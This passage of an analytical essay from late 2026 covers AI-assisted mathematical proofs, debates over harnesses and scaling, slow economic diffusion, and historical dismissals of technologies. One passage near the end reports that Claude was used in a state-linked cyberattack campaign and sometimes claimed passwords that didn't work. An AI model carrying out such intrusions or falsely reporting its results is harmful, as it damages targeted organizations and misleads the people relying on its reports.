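| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | September 2026 | A Lean proof exists, but three mathematicians say it doesn't correspond to the written proof |
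| OpenAI's large release | October 2026 | By November 12, nobody had run the standard checks on many of the results |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Certified on November 21 |
| A stronger Navier–Stokes result, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | November 2026 | Readable but incomplete, according to the mathematician Terence Tao |

The first row comes from the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and most of the checking details for the others come from Torres. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a two-year wait before it awards a Millennium prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A prize for the Riemann proof is therefore a long way off, even though there is little doubt that the proof is correct.

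### What the Riemann proof says about the methods

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that AI couldn't have achieved it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and nobody outside it can yet say exactly who contributed what.

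Human guidance doesn't explain all of the year's progress. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. One of them was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic also says that Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked earlier in 2026, but found a lesser result along the way.

It is still unknown whether Claude invented new mathematics. In *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof combined mostly familiar ideas, but that the new proof seemed to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much was conceptually new. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that people value proofs for the understanding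 they give, and nobody yet understands this one. Mathematicians have good reason to be dissatisfied with that, but a proof can be valid and very hard to find without being illuminating.

The proof's length is also a poor guide to its worth. Marcus complains that it runs to 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the real number was about 60,000. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

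Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which relied on brute force and didn't generalize. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and answer questions about law. He is more convincing when he says that mathematics has two advantages that medicine and business lack: a way to check every step, and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years writing.

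The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a far more alarming conclusion from the same point. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods should work on anything developers can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore agree about where the methods work best, but disagree about how much of the world's important work has answers a computer can check.

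### Did the companies prove Marcus right?

In an interview published on November 7, Marcus said that companies stopped merely enlarging their models in late 2023 and surrounded them with conventional software, but wouldn't admit it. The strongest evidence for this claim is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in March 2026. The code had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

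In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points at the center of Claude Code, written in the style of classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines neural networks with symbolic methods, and that scaling had nothing to do with it.

Conventional software fixes some failures that training doesn't. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to answer in an exact format, and it complied 93% of the time on OpenAI's test. Compliance reached 100% only when programmers added a rule that blocked any other output. A company that wants to cap refunds at $500 should likewise put the limit in the payment program, where the model can't override it.

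But counting lines of code doesn't show what makes an agent capable, because most of what a model knows is in its billions of numerical settings. A better test is to keep the surrounding software, or harness, fixed and change the model. Infobae reports that with the same minimal harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says his team deletes instructions and code with each new model. He says most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, handles security, permissions and automatic checks. If the harness supplied the intelligence, the team should have needed more of it as the agent improved.

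In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad with two systems, one that wrote its proofs in Lean and one specialized for geometry. In 2025 it reached gold-medal standard with a language model that worked entirely in ordinary language. Lean was essential for trusting the Riemann proof and probably for finding it, but a language model can evidently do difficult mathematics without a symbolic checker.

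The charge of concealment is also unfounded, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about building harnesses. Marcus deserves credit, though, for recommending hybrids early. In a 2022 essay he called for combining deep learning with symbols, when many prominent researchers dismissed the idea, and the most useful agents now do this.

However, Marcus's original argument was about what neural networks can learn, while his new one is about what a product contains. An engineer who writes a rule into the software supplies an ability that the model lacked. But when Claude writes a Lean proof, the kernel only checks the steps, so the model has to find them itself. If every model that uses a computer program counts as neurosymbolic, no success by an AI agent could be evidence against Marcus.

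He could make the claim testable again by naming tasks that models will fail without hand-written rules, however much developers train them. He has already said that hybrids are only a starting point, and that trustworthy AI will also need explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. The Riemann proof doesn't refute that. It also has almost no bearing on LeCun's objection about robots or Karpathy's about agents, which could prove famous theorems for years and still forget each day what they had learned about how an office works.

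## Does slow economic impact show that progress is overstated?

Slow economic impact is only weak evidence that AI progress is overstated, because organizations often take decades to adapt to a capable new technology. It is better evidence against the claim that AI can already do most office jobs unsupervised, since companies could use such a system without changing much else.

So far the effects on the whole economy are hard to see. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was average and unemployment was still under 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. In November Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said productivity growth "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside", according to Freedom Bunker's *Gensler Warns AI Bubble Will Burst Before 2028* (2026).

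### Four stages, each with its own delay

The normal technology view explains the delay by following a technology through four stages. It splits diffusion into two parts, with individuals starting to use a product first and organizations and legal systems adapting to it later. The table follows the slides by Kapoor and Narayanan.

| Stage | Example from AI | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
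| Invention | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into one approach and neglect others |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps its users | The last difficult cases take the longest, and a capable model may be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn what a tool is good for, and risky uses need safety checks |
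| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Companies have to reorganize, and laws and norms have to change |

One product that stalled between the first two stages is a tool the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital.

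Kapoor and Narayanan also think slow adoption holds back invention. They argue that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. This is plausible for robots and office work, but much less true of mathematics and programming, where models can practice on problems whose answers software can check.

AI's economic effect depends on how much people use it, not just on how many have tried it. AI may spread faster than electricity did because it doesn't need new wiring or machinery, and anyone with a phone can try a chatbot within minutes. But according to the slides, while 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, people used it during only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, labor productivity rises by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. The usage figures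 are surely too low now, but they show how a large share of adults can use a technology without much effect on national statistics.

### How factories took up electricity

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known delay of this kind in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until about 1920.

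A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines. Owners built factories several stories high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. When a shaft broke, every machine on it stopped.

The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up cheap single-story buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

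Owners had sensible reasons to wait. Their steam plants had years of use left, electricity was expensive until power companies grew, and few engineers or architects knew how to design the new kind of factory. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the previous decade. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of that acceleration.

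Weak early productivity figures don't show whether a technology will eventually succeed. Someone who judged electric motors by the figures of 1900 would have badly underestimated them, but a technology that was going to disappoint could have produced the same figures. Economists remember electric motors because they succeeded. Nobody in 1900 doubted that an electric motor could run all day, whereas reliability is still one of the main problems with AI agents.

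### Solow's paradox and the J-curve

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. People now call this Solow's paradox. The gains showed up later, when productivity growth sped up for a decade starting in the mid-1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve attributed roughly two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to information technology.

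Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed one reason for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company has 100 employees and asks ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Statisticians count the hours of all 100 but only the output of the other 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten have made something valuable. When the new process later raises output, statisticians count the increase but still leave out the investment behind it, so measured productivity rises too fast. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

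Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated that counting this hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would put American productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official level.

The J-curve is easy to abuse because promoters of any disappointing technology can say it is still in the early dip. But the theory also predicts that companies should be spending heavily on retraining and reorganization, and that early adopters should eventually pull ahead of similar companies. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found roughly this pattern among American manufacturers that adopted older kinds of industrial AI. Their productivity fell at first and the early adopters later grew faster, but nobody has yet shown the same for language models.

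### Acemoglu's estimate

Skeptics often cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% per year. An early draft put the ten-year figure at 0.71%, and Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned readers that this was the total for the decade.

The method is simple. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that when some tasks become cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is approximately

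productivity gain = share of output affected × average cost saving

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Both inputs come from earlier studies. Acemoglu takes about 20% of the economy's tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He averages the results of two experiments, one on customer service and one on writing, to get a 27% reduction in labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying the two inputs gives 0.66%, which he thinks may still be too high because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and to judge.

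The 23% is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which a company has to pay for a custom system for each task, while one language model can do many tasks with little customization. The experiments used early chatbots, so the cost saving is also out of date. Changing these inputs has a large effect:

| Change to the inputs | Share of output affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years |
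|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Automating half of the exposed tasks is profitable | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Automating all of the exposed tasks is profitable | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The cost saving doubles | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| Automating all of the exposed tasks is profitable and the saving doubles | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |

Even the last row amounts to less than 0.6 percentage points a year. That would be a large gain for an economy whose total factor productivity has been growing by about 0.4% a year, but it is far below the explosive growth some AI researchers expect.

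Other economists have used the same formula with their own inputs. Aghion and Bunel's *What AI means for growth and jobs* estimates between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. If the cost saving stayed at 14.4%, AI would have to affect about 86% of output to reach the top of that range, so the top estimate depends on larger savings as well as wider use. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) instead assumed that AI would resemble earlier technological revolutions and got 0.8–1.3 points a year. An OECD study, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimates 0.25–0.6 points.

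*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's, which is 0.7–1.8 points a year. Anthropic's estimate uses records of what people ask Claude to do, so it covers far more kinds of work than two experiments. But Claude itself estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI, and Anthropic couldn't see how much time people later spent checking and correcting the answers. Anthropic also sells Claude. Haskel and Corrado report that projections for labor productivity across the literature vary nearly 30-fold, from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.

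*Contra Acemoglu on AI* raises a more basic objection, that the calculation leaves out the ways AI could matter most. The formula counts cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, but not new drugs, better batteries, or a faster rate of invention across the economy. The same critique argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make discoveries with large amounts of computing power. Acemoglu's defense is that such discoveries are unlikely to have much effect within ten years. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make faster research more believable, but a proof doesn't raise output until somebody finds a use for it.

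Acemoglu's figure shows how small the gain would be if AI stayed about as useful as it was in 2023 and spread slowly. It can't show that AI is weak, because calculating it required him to assume how capable AI was.

### What happens when programmers use AI

Programming should be one of the first fields to show a gain, since AI systems are especially good at it and programmers adopted them early. But the results have been mixed.

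In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, each of whom had worked for years on a large open-source project. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with models from Anthropic. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still thought it had made them 20% faster.

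The trial was small, and its confidence interval ran from a slowdown of about 2% to one of about 39%. The developers also knew their code extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. The more lasting result is the gap between the time developers thought AI saved them and what METR measured, which casts doubt on every survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

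METR began a larger trial later in 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, which was also compatible with no effect. METR considered neither figure reliable because some developers had refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks where AI helped most. By early 2026 the slowdown had probably become a speedup of unknown size.

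Individual tasks are only part of a software project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2026) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Adopters added nearly four times as much code in the first month as they otherwise would have, but the increase was gone after two months. The code remained about 40% more complex, and automatic checks flagged about 30% more potential problems, which helped slow the projects down later. The projects adopted Cursor by early 2025, before coding agents became much better, so the size of the effect may have changed.

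Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar gap between code and finished software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that, by their estimates, AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads hadn't risen to match.

A simple model shows how 180% can turn into 30%. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes only the coding faster, by a factor of 2.8. The time per release falls to

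0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so a team can make about 30% more releases. If coding became instantaneous, the time would still be 0.64 of what it was, and releases would rise by only 56%. The rest of the work (deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it with users) would set the pace. The 36% is simply the figure that fits the results, and some of the extra code may have been worthless. But a model that gets much better at coding can have a modest effect on software for this reason alone.

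### Companies and young workers

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they use AI. In September 2023 fewer than 4% said they did, and by September 2025 about 10% did. The Bureau then broadened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the change in wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in AI use. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share on the new question had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months.

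That growth is steady but hardly explosive. The survey counts a business that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around it, so it measures whether businesses have started using AI much better than how much they use it. It also gives a small bakery the same weight as a bank, although large companies use AI more.

Effects on employment have appeared first among beginners. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compare young workers in the most exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones at the same company. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to their peers since late 2022. In their August 2026 update the gap was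 19%. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

Comparing workers within a company rules out the explanation that AI-heavy companies were doing badly, but not other causes that affected particular occupations. For example, technology companies hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and 2022, and then interest rates rose. The growing gap is harder to blame on that hiring spree as the years pass. However, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to 2024 and found no effect on pay or hours, ruling out an average effect of more than about 2%. An average over all ages could still hide a loss among the youngest workers.

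A real effect of this size would also barely show in the unemployment rate. If the affected young workers made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would remove about 0.4% of all jobs, even if none of them found other work. *Nasdaq rebounds but posts fourth straight weekly decline* (2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, which is compatible with a serious problem for new graduates.

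### Revenue, share prices and the bubble

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the other economic indicators. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September, also citing unnamed sources. Annualized revenue usually multiplies a recent month's revenue by 12, so a good month can inflate it. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, pointed to a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion below earlier projections.

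Even so, customers are paying a great deal for AI, which would be hard to explain if it were useless. The two companies' combined reported revenue would still equal less than half a percent of American economic output, and some of it comes from abroad, so it can grow several-fold without noticeably affecting national growth.

Share prices, by contrast, fell in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 5.5%, which Mint's *What led to crash and bounce back in just 2 sessions* (2026) linked to fears that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would lead to limits on data centers. Jensen Huang then resigned as head of Nvidia amid a scandal. On November 13, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus noted that Nvidia had lost 29% of its value in six months and that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had lost 54%. Three days later, in *Game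 over, man?* (2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have finally popped. He expected Nvidia to stop financing the companies that buy its chips, and argued that AI developers can't make lasting profits because none has a technical advantage the others can't copy.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and briefly reached a value of $2 trillion. The next day its shares fell 9% and the Nasdaq fell 5.3%, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*. On November 23 Nvidia's board gave Huang his job back. Nvidia rose 31% that day and the Nasdaq rose 6.5%, according to International Business Times' *Nasdaq Drops 1.8% as Nvidia Tumbles 5% and Chip Stocks Retreat*. By December 1 the Nasdaq was up almost 7% for the year, and Anthropic's shares were about a third above their initial price. But The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher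 as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) put Nvidia about 34% below its October record. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell another 2.3% on December 4.

"Game over" was premature, given the rebound, but Marcus may still be right about the bubble. Lenders were less impressed by Huang's return than shareholders were. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing* reported that CoreWeave's bonds traded near 72 cents on the dollar two days later, a record low. Marcus, who has warned about the economics of AI since August 2023, admits high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

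We can learn almost nothing about what AI can do from the November stock market swings. Nvidia's value rose by nearly a third in a day because a man was reinstated in his job, though no model had improved over the weekend. The Nasdaq fell 5.3% on November 20, the same day that Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR published its finding about week-long tasks.

Profits are a poor guide to technological progress too. If several companies can build equally good models, they will compete on price, and most of the benefit will go to their customers. Solar panels became cheap and useful while many of their manufacturers went bankrupt. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create. Marcus's argument about copying is therefore a good reason to doubt the companies' valuations but not their models, because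 the low profits would come from competition rather than weak technology.

Gary Gensler, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects the AI bubble to burst before November 2028. Freedom Bunker reports that he cited the booms in railroads, electricity and the internet as precedents. Each of those technologies transformed the economy after many of its investors lost money. A crash could still slow AI progress, because developers need enormous sums to train larger models, but it would not show that earlier progress was fake.

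### What the delay can and can't show

Average growth and low unemployment fit the normal technology view, as Thompson observed. They also fit the views that AI is weak and that it will transform the economy soon but hasn't started, so they don't favor any of the three. Delay is also compatible with almost any eventual effect, since electric motors had a huge effect after 40 years and many other slow technologies never had one.

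To judge whether slow economic impact reflects on the technology, it helps to find where the benefits get lost. If programmers with AI wrote no more usable code than those without it, the technology would probably be the problem. The studies by He's and Demirer's teams suggest that many programmers now produce much more code, but that much of the gain is lost in reviewing, maintaining and releasing it. Some of that loss is an organizational problem, but some is a fault in the technology, because better code would take less work to review. OpenAI's agents also fail at more than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks, which slow management alone does not explain.

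The delay does count against claims that AI can already replace whole workers. Factory owners had to rebuild for electricity, but an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does would need only the employee's accounts and instructions. Even if old companies hesitated, new ones could start with AI staff, undercut their rivals and grow quickly, which should be visible within a few years. This hasn't happened on any large scale. Such a system could still appear later, and the 40 years it took to electrify factories would be a poor guide to how fast it would spread.

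Slow diffusion is less reassuring when it comes to misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But criminals can deploy it without retraining a workforce, satisfying a regulator or waiting for competitors to adapt. In 2024 fraudsters used faked video of executives to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work.

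Attackers can also tolerate far less reliability than companies can. No business would let an agent issue refunds if it got 95% of them wrong. An attacker whose agent fails 95% of the time, and who tries 30 independent targets, still has a 79% chance of getting into at least one:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Attackers face some of the same limits as everyone else. In the 2025 campaign, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps, only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. However, hospitals and small towns have to buy the tools, train their staff and replace old software, so the slow adaptation that delays AI's benefits can also leave them exposed to attacks for longer.

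## Is it riskier to dismiss a technology than to prepare for it?

Hospitals, companies and governments take years to adapt, so they often have to decide whether to prepare for a technology before anyone knows if it will arrive. Dismissing it is the riskier choice when the possible loss is very large, preparing costs little and the preparations would help. A 1% probability can then be enough to justify preparing. But the argument weakens when nobody can say whether the probability is closer to 10% or 0.1%, or when the preparations themselves do harm.

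### Dismissals that failed and dismissals that held

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech the next day and was annoyed enough to look for a way to do it. He realized that if a neutron, an uncharged particle discovered the year before, could set off a reaction that released energy and more neutrons, those neutrons would set off further reactions, and the process would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934, although he didn't know of any element that would produce one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December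 1942.

Rutherford's remark was narrower than people usually remember. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that he was discussing protons fired from a new accelerator, which really are a hopeless way to produce energy. The *New York Times* reported that he was referring only to "the means at present at our disposal", but other papers dropped the qualification. Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told readers in New Zealand that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine. Yet *Nature*'s account of the same talk, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), described the neutron as "a very powerful weapon of research", so the particle Szilard needed was already part of the discussion.

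Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. Backreaction quotes the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford saw that neutrons might work and played down the idea because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous failed forecast was partly an attempt to delay atomic energy.

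Simon Newcomb, an astronomer with a worldwide reputation, gave a much fuller argument against flying machines in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Small machines therefore have the advantage, so Newcomb expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, and expected it to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a person would require some new metal or new force.

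Newcomb repeated the claim in an October 1903 article. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later reported that he had considered it proven that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Todayinsci reproduces a qualification from the 1903 article, where Newcomb wrote that the twentieth century would quite likely discover natural forces that made such flights possible. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later without using any newly discovered forces.

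Newcomb's geometry was correct, but a larger machine can make up for its relatively small wings by flying faster. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine with every dimension doubled needs only about 41% more speed. He also wrote that a machine would fall "like a wounded bird" if its engine stopped, but Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides without an engine in the 1890s.

Other confident dismissals have held up. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Physicists objected that known fusion reactions producing the reported heat would have released enough neutrons to kill anyone in the laboratory. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed. Believers kept working, and scientists from 15 countries attended a conference on cold fusion in Nagoya a few years later, but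 nobody has built a working device.

In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Within about a month, other laboratories traced the sudden drop in its resistance to an impurity, copper sulfide, and found that pure crystals of the material were insulators.

Even Newcomb made a good dismissal in the same article. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and he compared the plan to blowing up water in New York Harbor to produce a high tide. He concluded more generally that having seen many wonders doesn't make it reasonable to expect one that people have long sought and never found.

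These stories show that an eminent expert can be wrong about a technology that is only weeks away. They can't show how often this happens, just as a list of late technologies can't show how often technologies are late. Most forgotten dismissals were correct, because people rarely write about machines that never worked.

The stories do suggest looking at how much a dismissal rules out. Rutherford correctly said that one method wouldn't work, while Newcomb ruled out every combination of known materials and machines, which he couldn't have checked. The stories also suggest that an easy test is more useful than either side's reputation. Laboratories could check LK-99 in weeks, so wrongly dismissing it would have done little harm. No comparable experiment can show whether a future AI system will be dangerous.

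### What an expert's denial is worth

In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed the rule of thumb that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible, but very probably wrong when calling something impossible. People now call this Clarke's first law.

Arthur C. Clarke claimed that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. As a statistical claim, this is almost certainly false. Elderly physicists have been correctly telling inventors for two centuries that perpetual motion is impossible. Isaac Asimov later added that when the public enthusiastically supports an idea that elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right. Cold fusion fits this correction well.

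Clarke's explanation of the errors is more useful than his law. He blamed Newcomb's mistake on a "failure of nerve", because the facts needed to see that flight was possible were already available. He blamed Rutherford's on a "failure of imagination", because nobody had yet discovered the fact that mattered. An expert can avoid the first kind of error by calculating more carefully, but can only guard against the second by leaving some probability for undiscovered facts.

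In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that experts will keep calling AGI distant until it is too late to prepare. He begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students complete questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hesitate mainly because they don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He expects there to be signs that AGI is approaching but never an equivalent of the alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what each advance means.

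He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Not knowing how to do something feels the same fifty years before the breakthrough as it does two years before. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The player should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds.

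The public can be slower still. Three months after the Wrights flew, a survey of aeronautics in Popular Science Monthly (1904) described only "dawnings" of a solution. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes the conclusion that Yudkowsky draws: people can act without an alarm, or they can wait until acting won't help much. (MIRI is the research institute he co-founded.)

Yudkowsky is right that AGI feeling far away is poor evidence that it is far away. But if it would feel the same at two years as at fifty, the feeling is no evidence that it is near either. The die player also knows the odds of each roll, and nobody knows the odds for AGI. His nuclear example supports his argument less well than he suggests, because physicists, at least, had something close to an alarm. Physicists in several countries repeated the splitting of uranium within weeks of the announcement in January 1939, and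 by August Szilard had persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a warning to President Roosevelt.

Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another said AI wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of progress. But both answers seem to have held up. AI systems passed 90% on the schemas in 2019, apparently just after the two years ran out, and home robots still can't reliably unload a dishwasher. The two researchers knew more about the near future than he thought, although knowing what AI can't do within two years is little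 help in predicting what it will do in fifteen.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, is more concerned with experts who deny the risk than with those who misjudge the date. Yudkowsky borrows Russell's analogy that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would say it was too early to think about it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell observes that AI researchers insisted for decades that machines could match human intelligence, but some began to deny this when people asked what would happen if they succeeded. He compares them to a bus driver who steers toward a cliff and promises that the bus will run out of fuel first.

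That is a fair complaint about a company that raises money to build AGI and answers safety questions by saying AGI is impossible. It doesn't apply to skeptics such as Hanna and Bender, who aren't trying to build AGI and want the companies that are to stop claiming it could be catastrophic. Russell's alien analogy also assumes that AGI is coming, which is what the skeptics dispute, because the astronomers in it have already seen the ship.

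### A rule for deciding

Szilard later recalled a conversation from early 1939 about whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi called it a remote possibility. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, asked what he meant by that, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if they might die of it.

Rabi's point is that the probability worth acting on depends on the stakes. Suppose a disaster would cost L and has probability p. Preparing costs C, whether or not the disaster happens, and averts a share r of the loss. The expected costs are

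without preparation: pL

with preparation: C + p(1 − r)L

Preparing is cheaper on average if C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

p > C / (rL)

If preparation costs 1 unit (C), the disaster would cost 1,000 (L), and preparing would avert a tenth of that loss (r = 0.1), the threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Preparing is worthwhile if the disaster is more likely than that, so a person who thinks there is a 98% chance it will never happen can still be right to prepare. The threshold is low because the loss is so much larger than the cost of preparing, and it would fall to 0.1% if preparation averted the whole loss.

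The rule is much less helpful when the probability is uncertain. Suppose reasonable people's estimates run from 0.1% to 10%:

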